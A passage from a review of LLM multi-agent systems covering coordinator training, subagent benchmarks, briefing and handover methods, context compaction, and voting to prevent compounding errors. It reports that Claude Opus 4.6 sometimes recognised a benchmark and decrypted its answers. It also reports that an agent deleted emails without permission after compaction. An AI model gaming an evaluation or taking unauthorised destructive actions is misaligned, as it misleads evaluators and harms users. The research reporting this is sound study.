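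Each extra agent also adds a lot of reading in this design. With *n* agents and three rounds there are 3*n* turns, and each turn rereads all the earlier ones. Before the final answer, the agents read 3*n*(3*n* − 1)/2 messages, or 66 with four agents and 276 with eight. Subagents under a coordinator don't read each other's work, so doubling their number only doubles the number of reports. The best size for a discussion group is therefore a poor guide to the best size for a team that divides its work.

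Results from other arrangements also suggest that the number of agents matters less than how much text each one has to read. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues in which agents passed messages only along the links of a network. As the number of agents grew to hundreds or thousands, performance followed a logistic curve, rising and then leveling off. The system with a shared store of findings, whose reported gains extended up to 128 agents, also limited what each agent had to read.

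Commercial systems already allow larger teams. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, says that its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives Moonshot's figures for the model's successor, K2.6, as 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. These figures are upper limits and don't show that 300 subagents perform better than 30.

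### Training a model to coordinate

In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as coordinators, the coordinator chooses each new subagent's role, underlying model, tools and starting context during the run. A model can be good enough to do the parts of a task and still be bad at directing them. In one experiment, *SwarmResearch* (2026) reduced the coordinator's job to choosing which earlier solution the next subagent should try to improve, without writing briefs or contributing ideas. MiniMax-M2.5 worked as a subagent but struggled even with this limited role, so the experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as coordinator.

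Anthropic's effort rules improved coordination through the prompt, whereas Moonshot trained a model to coordinate. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model practises dividing tasks and is rewarded according to how well it did. The training changes only the coordinator, and the subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model.

Keeping the subagents fixed makes it easier for the coordinator to learn from the outcome. The final answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even when nine out of ten subagents did good work. If all the agents were learning at once, the reward would not show which of them should change. With fixed subagents, the coordinator can treat their reports like any other tool's results and learn which ways of dividing a task tend to succeed.

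The reward has three parts:

*r* = λ₁ *r*_parallel + λ₂ *r*_finish + *r*_perf

The last term, *r*_perf, measures whether the system solved the task. On its own it often led to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator stops delegating. The term *r*_parallel therefore rewards starting subagents. But a coordinator can earn that reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, much like the early Anthropic system with its 50 subagents. To discourage this, *r*_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so in the end only success on the task counts.

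Moonshot also limits the time a run may take, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (*S*_main,ₜ + maxᵢ *S*_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

The critical-step count for each stage *t* is the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the coordinator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps, although the agents took 63 in total. Starting ten more subagents with 10 steps each would leave the count at 41. Dividing the longest piece into two pieces of 20 steps would lower it to 21. A coordinator with a limit on critical steps therefore benefits from dividing the work evenly, but not from adding subagents that don't shorten the stage.

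The training tasks required either broad searching or several separate lines of reasoning, and were hard to finish sequentially within the step limit. The prompts did not tell the model to use subagents. During training, both its accuracy and the number of subagents it ran in parallel increased.

On WideSearch, a benchmark that involves collecting many facts from different sources, the finished system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with larger savings at higher target scores. In its announcement of the model, Moonshot also reports an 80% shorter running time in internal tests. Moonshot made all these measurements itself. Critical steps measure waiting time rather than total computation, because they leave out the work of every subagent except the slowest.

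It is less clear how much the training contributed. Moonshot's main results compare the trained coordinator and its subagents with a single agent, but not with the same model coordinating subagents before this training, so they can't separate the benefit of learning to delegate from the benefit of having subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other industrial system whose developer disclosed training the coordinator by reinforcement learning. It also notes that Moonshot has not released enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

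### Teams and single agents in developers' 2026 tests

Anthropic publishes similar comparisons in its system cards, the documents it releases with new models. Each developer in the table tested its own model. BrowseComp scores are percentages of correct answers, while WideSearch and DeepSearchQA scores are F1. DeepSearchQA questions require complete lists of answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents | Gain in points |
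|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | 74.0 | 82.1 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | BrowseComp | about 84 | 86.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSearchQA | 91.3 | 92.5 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5, full history kept | BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, old history discarded | BrowseComp | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

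In the two BrowseComp rows for Kimi K2.5, the gain from subagents depends heavily on the baseline. Kimi Team emphasises the 17.8-point gain over a single agent that kept its full history and could run out of room. Discarding the history whenever it grew too long raised the single agent's score by 14.3 points, which reduces the subagents' gain to 3.5 points. According to Kimi Team's notes on the tests, the single agent on WideSearch did not discard its history this way, and any task that overflowed its context window counted as a failure. Some of the 6.3-point gain there may therefore come from avoiding overflow. Moonshot designed its in-house test to reward parallel work, so a large gain on it is unsurprising.

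The Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a stronger baseline, a single agent that could compact its history every 50,000 tokens and continue up to a total of 10 million. In the BrowseComp team, the coordinator's only tool was the ability to start subagents. It compacted its history at 50,000 tokens and could use a million in total, while each subagent had a 200,000-token context window. If each report took 4,000 tokens, the coordinator would have to compact after about twelve reports.

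The team's 2.8-point advantage is about as large as chance could produce between two independent runs on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. However, Anthropic compared the team with the best of several single-agent settings, which favours the single agent. The DeepSearchQA difference is smaller, and it is less certain because each single-agent score comes from one run. The card gives that gain as 1.4 points, but the two scores it reports differ by 1.2. On DeepSearchQA, the coordinator and every subagent could each use up to 3 million tokens, so a coordinator with three subagents could use more than the single agent's 10 million. The card doesn't report the total number of tokens the team used on either benchmark.

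Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, gained 8.1 points from subagents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which is too much to be chance. The single-agent score alone does not predict the gain, because the systems also differ in their tools, limits and training. Sonnet 4.6 was the weaker of the two Claude models and gained more. Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same single-agent score as Sonnet 4.6 (74.9 against 74.0) but gained less than half as much.

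A team's extra searching can also turn up answers in unintended ways. In a few BrowseComp runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested, then found and decrypted the answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a news summary of Anthropic's findings, reports a rate of unintended solutions of 0.87% with multiple agents and 0.24% with one. Anthropic corrected both of Sonnet 4.6's BrowseComp scores after finding more such cases. Each score fell by less than a point, so such cases explain little of the team's advantage.

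By 2026, a single agent no longer needed subagents to use more tokens than fit in its context window. Opus 4.6's accuracy on BrowseComp rose substantially as Anthropic raised the token limit from one million to ten million, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from a higher limit. At the same average token use, Opus 4.6 also scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which is about seven times the gain from adding subagents.

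A later model may leave even less room for subagents to help. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 review* lists a BrowseComp score of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. This is probably a single-agent score, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers multi-agent BrowseComp in a separate section. If so, Opus 5 alone does better than Opus 4.6 did with a team. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is also better at delegating to subagents without being told to, so a stronger model may improve the team as well as the single agent.

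## Briefing subagents and getting their findings back

Information can get lost both in a coordinator's briefs and in its subagents' reports. Suppose a user wants to know which current directors a list of companies share, and the coordinator assigns each company to a different subagent. If the briefs don't specify current directors, some subagents will list directors who have retired. Without a common rule for writing names, one subagent may write "Robert Lee" and another "Bob Lee" for the same person. A subagent that finds a merger between its company and another on the list may not report it, so the subagent working on the other company never gets this information.

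### Cognition's two principles

In June 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that such losses were reason enough to avoid multi-agent systems. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a coordinator building a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The coordinator asks one subagent for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that moves up and down. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, and a final agent has to combine the two.

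Yan considers copying the user's request into both briefs insufficient, because in a real product the request is usually spread over a conversation, and the coordinator has often used tools before deciding how to divide the work. Any detail from the conversation or tool use could change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore to share full traces (complete records of what an agent saw and did), not just individual messages.

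Even with full traces, two subagents working at the same time may still draw the bird and the background in different styles, because nobody specified a style and neither can see what the other chose. Yan's second principle is therefore that actions carry implicit decisions and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. A more detailed brief helps only with the decisions the coordinator thought of in advance.

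Yan recommended a single agent that works through the parts in order, with a separate model to compress the history if it grows too long. The Flappy Bird example is imaginary and the post contains no measurements, but the post does describe a similar real failure. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model carry it out, and slight ambiguities in the description often led to wrong edits.

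### What belongs in a brief

Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its coordinator at first wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains.

With invented details, an adequate brief for the first of those subagents might read:

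- **Objective:** Find out which types of chip carmakers could not get in 2021, and how many vehicles each of the five largest carmakers failed to build as a result. The user supplies car parts and is deciding how much stock to keep, so the length of the delays matters most.
- **Output format:** Return a table with one row per carmaker, giving the chip type, the delay, the number of vehicles and the source. Below it, list any searches that failed and anything unexpected that could affect the other subagents' work.
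- **Tools and sources:** Use web search and the carmakers' annual reports. Use news articles only where a company gives no figure.
- **Boundaries:** Cover 2021 only. Other subagents are researching the supply chains of 2025 and government subsidies. Stop after 15 tool calls, and mark missing figures as missing instead of estimating them.

The sentence about the user's purpose gives the subagent information that only the coordinator had, so it can make sensible choices that the brief doesn't cover. The boundaries prevent the duplicated work in Anthropic's example. The request for failed searches and unexpected findings lets the subagent report what a table would leave out. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, also recommends stating the success criteria and when the subagent should stop and report uncertainty.

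### Errors in briefs and reports

A detailed brief can do harm if the details are wrong. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that each required several facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. They compared a single agent that had web search with a coordinator that could not search but could send each item to a subagent running the same model. The subagents started with empty histories and returned only their final answers. Together they could make up to twice as many searches as the single agent.

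The table gives the average share of facts that four models from 2025 got right. It splits the facts into those from before the models' knowledge cutoff, which they might remember from training, and later ones, which they had to look up.

| System | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator that may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
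| Coordinator that must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation lowered scores most on facts the coordinator could not know. GPT-5 scored 0.89 on growth rates for 2025 as a single agent and 0.35 when it had to delegate. Coordinators often added details to their briefs, and for recent facts many of these details were wrong. One coordinator needed the publication year of the book *The Calamity Club*, but assumed it was a film and told the subagent to look for one.

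Subagents also left out information when they reported back. One that could not open the World Bank's website did not report the problem, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report failed searches, but the gains were limited. Accurate reporting would not have solved every problem, because coordinators sometimes relied on their own memory over a subagent's research.

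Although the facts were independent of each other, four or five lookups rarely strain a context window, so division had little to offer here.

### Five ways to hand over context

A short brief is one of several ways to pass on what an agent knows, and each keeps different information.

| Method | What the receiver gets | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short brief | What the writer thought to include | Very few tokens | Missing or invented details |
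| Full trace | A record of every action and result, including failed attempts | A long input | Following the first agent's wrong turns |
| Copy of the whole context | Everything the coordinator has seen, as the subagent's own history | The coordinator's full history, once for each subagent | Outdated conclusions and context rot |
| Shared files | Exact results, to read when needed | Extra steps to find and read them | Not knowing why a file looks as it does |
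| Compaction | The goal and the current state of the work | One call to write the summary | Lost instructions and unexplained observations |

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured several of these on coding tasks. They interrupted an agent partway through, kept its files as they were, and had a new agent finish the job. Every new agent received the files and the original task, and some also received a free-form summary, notes with fixed headings, or the old agent's trace. The first agent always used Qwen3.6-27B. The table covers 181 interruptions, and "events" is the median number of actions and tool results the new agent needed.

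| Received besides the files | Length of first prompt (characters) | Solved by Qwen | Events, Qwen | Solved by Devstral | Events, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7,200 | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Full trace | 87,000 | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Summary | 9,800 | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Notes with fixed headings | 10,000 | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

A new agent given only the files could see what had changed but had to work out why, and it often repeated tests the first agent had already run. Agents given the trace saved the most effort and solved the most tasks. With the summary, Qwen did nearly as well from a starting prompt about a ninth as long, and it used fewer tokens over the whole run. The notes' gains in solved tasks were statistically reliable for Devstral but too small to be reliable for Qwen.

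Whether a trace helps also depends on which model wrote it. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), Ganz, Nacson and colleagues switched models partway through coding tasks, always keeping the edited files. The table shows how much of the stronger model's advantage over the weaker one each handover preserved. A value of 100% would mean that the mixed run did as well as the stronger model alone.

| Switch | Full trace | Summary by the first model | No trace |
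|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| GPT, weaker to stronger | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| GPT, stronger to weaker | 79% | 72% | 53% |

The stronger model did best without the weaker model's history. With the Claude pair, discarding the weaker model's work and restarting solved more tasks than continuing from its full trace, and cost $0.90 a task instead of $1.61. The weaker model, however, benefited from the stronger model's history. Many systems pair a strong coordinator with cheaper subagents. These results suggest giving such subagents plenty of background and keeping their raw histories away from the coordinator, although the experiment tested one model taking over from another, not subagents working on separate parts of a task.

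Some products let a coordinator start a subagent with a copy of its whole context, often called a fork. This preserves the user's exact instructions, but also any conclusion the coordinator has since abandoned. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, gave small models a task with enough evidence to solve it, a correct earlier conclusion and up to 32 copies of an outdated one. Qwen3-1.7B was right 66% of the time with the evidence alone and about 47% with both conclusions added. Versions with at least 4 billion parameters did better with the conclusions added, because they used the correct one and ignored the outdated one. When the correct conclusion was removed, even these larger versions followed the outdated one at least 90% of the time. Across four model sizes, passing on only the correct conclusion gave an average accuracy of 95%, compared with 74% for copying everything.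 But a real coordinator may not know which conclusion is correct, as the researchers did.

Subagents can exchange exact results through shared files instead of sending them through the coordinator. Anthropic recommends that subagents save code, reports and similar outputs outside the conversation and return only a reference, so that no agent has to copy or paraphrase them. Files can also carry part of a brief. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a project that turned mathematics into machine-checkable proofs. The coordinator could attach a style guide, a list of statements already known to be false, or a memo from a subagent that had searched the library for useful results. With that memo, a later subagent could write its proof without repeating the search.

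### Summaries of summaries

In these coding tasks, the new agent could inspect the files and rediscover whatever the notes left out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) ruled this out by having agents play 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each attempt started from a different situation, so only knowledge of the rules carried over. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters, and agents that received them almost always won.

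In one setup, a single agent played eight attempts and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one attempt each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, which lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history. For most models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt.

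Two further arrangements show where the loss occurs. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts. In the other, it received a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the complete record. The loss then divides into three parts:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most points, it scored 4.24 out of 5 as a single agent (*M*), 4.29 with the full record (*F*), 3.47 with notes written from the full record (*C*) and 1.65 in the ordinary chain (*R*). Changing the agent did not lower the score, which rose by 0.05. Shortening the record once lowered it by 0.82, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. Games chosen for their large losses may exaggerate the effect, but over all 56 games, notes written from the full record still recovered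 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

Instructions to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open hardly helped, leaving the score on those ten games at 1.57. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for observations that nobody could yet explain. Such an observation may make sense only when compared with one from a later attempt, so a writer has little reason to include it in a short note.

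A coordinator that merges reports in several stages also writes summaries of summaries. Liu's results suggest keeping the subagents' original records and writing each new summary from those. The games are artificial and 300 characters is very short, so the loss may be much larger or smaller in real work. The second-largest cause of the loss also depended on the model. For GPT-5.6 Terra, shortening the full record once caused as large a loss as shortening it repeatedly.

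### Instructions that compaction drops

Compaction is a handover from an agent to itself through a summary, and it can lose the user's instructions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

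In the paper's larger tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. The researchers had inserted most of them into long, often unrelated conversations, where a summariser could easily treat them as leftover text. Over 90% were preserved when a separate program collected the user's instructions and attached them to the summary.

Summaries of real sessions lose fewer instructions, but they lose some kinds much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of the requests for features, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program without copying it or using the internet. On average, about one of the task's three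 rules was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth.

These losses barely affected the task scores of the models with the largest context windows. An agent can reread its code to see what it is building, but a rule such as "don't touch the payment system" may exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction, but this did not improve scores. A brief can also lose the user's restrictions if the coordinator includes only the goal, so it is safer to have ordinary code copy them into every brief.

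Summaries can also add claims that the agent never observed. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on an entry in a summary. After compaction, it could not tell which entries came from observations and which the summariser had inferred.

### One writer, several advisers

Even with full traces and shared files, two agents that write at the same time can make incompatible choices, which is Yan's second problem. One solution is to let only one agent write. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan notes that Claude Code and another coding agent, OpenCode, restricted their subagents to reading, so the subagents could search the code and report back, but the main agent made all the changes.

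By April 2026 Cognition had extended this idea into a qualified case for multi-agent systems. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still sees little real use of groups of agents that write in parallel, but says it works to have several agents contribute ideas or criticism while only one writes. The post relies on Cognition's own figures and on evidence from its own products.

Cognition has a second agent review the code that Devin writes, and found that this works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coding agent's context, which seems to contradict the advice to share context. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and may question an insecure design that the coding agent accepted because the user had asked for it. It also avoids the context rot that can build up over hours of coding. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request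 (a proposed set of code changes), and about 58% of these are severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

The coding agent still needs its own context to judge the reviewer's findings. It knows what the user asked for, so it can reject findings that are out of scope or would undo a deliberate choice. The post doesn't include the number of false alarms or the number of bugs a reviewer with shared context would find, so the claim that a clean start helps rests on Cognition's judgement.

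In another experiment, SWE-1.5, Cognition's small and fast coding model, could consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model did the work and decided when to ask for advice. It was poor at recognising when it was stuck and at choosing what to ask, which limited how much the stronger model could help. Cognition got better results by sending the adviser the full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?". The adviser also had to learn to tell the small model which file to read next instead of guessing at the file's contents. Yan reports that the arrangement works well between two strong models, Claude and GPT, but gives no scores.

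Devin can also act as a manager that divides a large task among other Devins. The other Devins presumably change code too, and Yan does not explain how this fits the single-writer rule. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they did not know well, and they wrongly assumed that the other agents could see what they saw. An agent that discovered something did not normally send the manager a message to pass on to the others. Cognition had to work on each of these problems separately, and Yan still lists as unsolved the question of how one agent's discovery should change what the others are doing.

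## Keeping errors from accumulating

Errors carry forward, so a longer chain of dependent steps is more likely to fail. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 1 in 23,000.

The same arithmetic gives the longest chain that a model can complete with a chosen probability *s*, if each step succeeds with probability *p*:

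steps = ln *s* / ln *p*

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a single-step test therefore corresponds to a chain ten times as long.

These figures assume that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If instead one run in ten starts with a misunderstanding that makes each step fail 10% of the time, and the other nine never fail, average accuracy is still 99% per step, but 90% of runs complete all 100 steps. If 99 of the steps always succeed and one always fails, the average is again 99%, but no run succeeds. Agents also repair some of their mistakes, for instance when a program they wrote doesn't run, and some mistakes don't affect the result.

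### Following a plan that is already known

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant over a long task that requires no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total and report the total.

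Almost all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when each was the only task, so the difficulty was in doing both while keeping track of the total.

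To find out why accuracy fell over time, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This may be because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

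Larger models were no less susceptible to earlier errors, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The scaffold also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped.

Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Without reasoning, no model that Sinha and colleagues tested could reliably add more than six numbers.

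For models that did not reason first, showing only the most recent turns improved accuracy considerably. This suited the task, because the latest total is all a model needs from the past. Asking models to recheck the total every turn worked less well, since the checks used up the context window and contained mistakes of their own. Taking a majority vote over several answers in each turn helped only slightly, and less than using the same number of tokens for step-by-step reasoning.

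Self-conditioning may also occur in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled it, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. Giving each piece of a task to a fresh call hides earlier mistakes from the model, but the next piece still receives any wrong result it depends on.

### One step per call, with a vote

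Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this kind of division to its limit with MAKER, a system that makes a separate call for every step and corrects errors before the next step begins. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

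Each call in MAKER receives the rules, the position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which both go into the next call.

The program calls the model several times for the same step and accepts the first answer to get *k* more votes than any other. It also discards replies that are too long or not in the required format, and makes new calls to replace them. Meyerson and colleagues didn't try to repair such replies because they had noticed that these often occurred when the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

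The vote works like a gambling game in which the lead moves up or down by one each time. Assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, and the mirror image is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. The right answer therefore wins with probability

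1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

At *p* = 0.99, a vote is 99 times as likely to be right as wrong. With *k* = 3, the right answer is 99³, or about 970,000, times as likely to win as the wrong one. That is still not enough for a million steps:

| Lead required | Expected wrong steps at *p* = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run at *p* = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run at *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 10,486 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
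| *k* = 2 | 107 | practically 0 | 35% |
| *k* = 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 99.9% |
| *k* = 4 | 0.01 | 99% | over 99.99% |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 requires only about a third more votes, because at this accuracy a step needs barely more than *k* votes. The required lead also grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on longer pieces is much less efficient, because a vote is right only if every move in it is right. At 99% accuracy per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that voting on pieces of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much.

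### The million-step run

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, with *k* = 3 and a limit of 750 tokens per reply. o3-mini made fewer errors per step, but the whole run would have cost more. By the formula, *k* = 3 gives a 95% chance of a perfect run only if the model gets at least 99.64% of steps right, so they first estimated gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy on a sample of steps.

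The system solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least three calls per step, or more than 3.1 million in total, and nearly all the cost came from the first three rounds of voting. The error rate was roughly 10% for replies longer than about 700 tokens and about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The errors were not fully independent. In a pilot test, two runs on the same 10,000 steps never went wrong on the same step, which suggested independence. But if errors had been independent in the full run, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two steps. With a higher token limit and a program that repaired badly formatted replies, both were wrong on far more. Stricter rules on reply length and format reduced shared errors, which mattered more than the rules' small effect on the average error rate.

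Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some replies the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk. It then moved disk 13 onto that peg, although disk 2 was on top. Some of these replies listed disk 13 at one end of the peg and some at the other. The program compared positions as well as moves, so it counted these as different answers and split the votes for the wrong move. The pilot sample had only a 1% chance of including this step.

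### Where voting fails

The run shows that a model can carry out a known procedure a million times without error, but not that it can find the procedure, because people supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. A short program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues reply that the puzzle lets them study execution separately from planning, and that the solution itself was not the point. They answer the objection that most real tasks tolerate a few errors by arguing that some safety-critical tasks don't, and that aiming for zero errors exposes problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

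The vote also relied on answers that a program could compare exactly. Two correct paragraphs in a report would rarely match word for word. The researchers suggest having a model decide which answers are equivalent, but the model's judgement can also be wrong.

Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any wrong one. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, raising *k* makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The right answer wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and under 2% with *k* = 10.

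In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They again supplied the strategy. Most steps were nearly error-free, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few of them wrong more than half the time. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. For the results in the voting column, an answer needed a lead of three votes, but suspicious replies were not discarded, unlike in MAKER.

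| Model and pieces per block | Moves | One step per call | With voting | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Task length does not explain these failures. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 16 pieces per block but none with 15, and all of these puzzles are thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle.

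The last column gives the results of Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD. It accepts a step if all the initial votes agree. If they don't, further calls predict eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before, and the program takes a vote among their predictions for the current step. Looking ahead can reveal that a move leads to a contradiction, which a call limited to one step cannot do. But LEAD still accepts a mistake that all the initial votes share. If o4-mini made the same mistake on a step 90% of the time, 13 votes would all agree on it in about a quarter of runs.

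GPT-5.2, a newer model, also did better on the larger puzzles when it could make any number of moves in one call before starting afresh than when it was limited to one move per call. After a correct first move, its later moves were usually correct too.

### Errors that votes share

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* has a formula for how far shared errors limit voting. Suppose a single vote is wrong with probability ε. With probability ρ, all the votes on a step are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent. The chance that a majority of *N* votes is wrong is then

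ρε + (1 − ρ) × (the chance that most of *N* independent votes are wrong)

As *N* grows, the second part shrinks to zero, but the first stays the same. In a million-step task with ε and ρ both at 1%, about 100 steps would go wrong no matter how many votes the system took. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, ρ would have to be below about five in a million. MAKER's success suggests that shared errors were extremely rare on the Towers of Hanoi, but they are common elsewhere.

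In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models had to plan a sequence of tool calls. One small model's vote sometimes chose a wrong plan when a correct one was among the candidates, and repeating the procedure led to the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 such cases. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that when a vote among 16 answers went wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so better selection could not have corrected the other 57% of errors.

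One remedy is to use several different models. Pushkin and Abbé found that their models had trouble with largely different steps, but different models can also share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. The vote included weaker models, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

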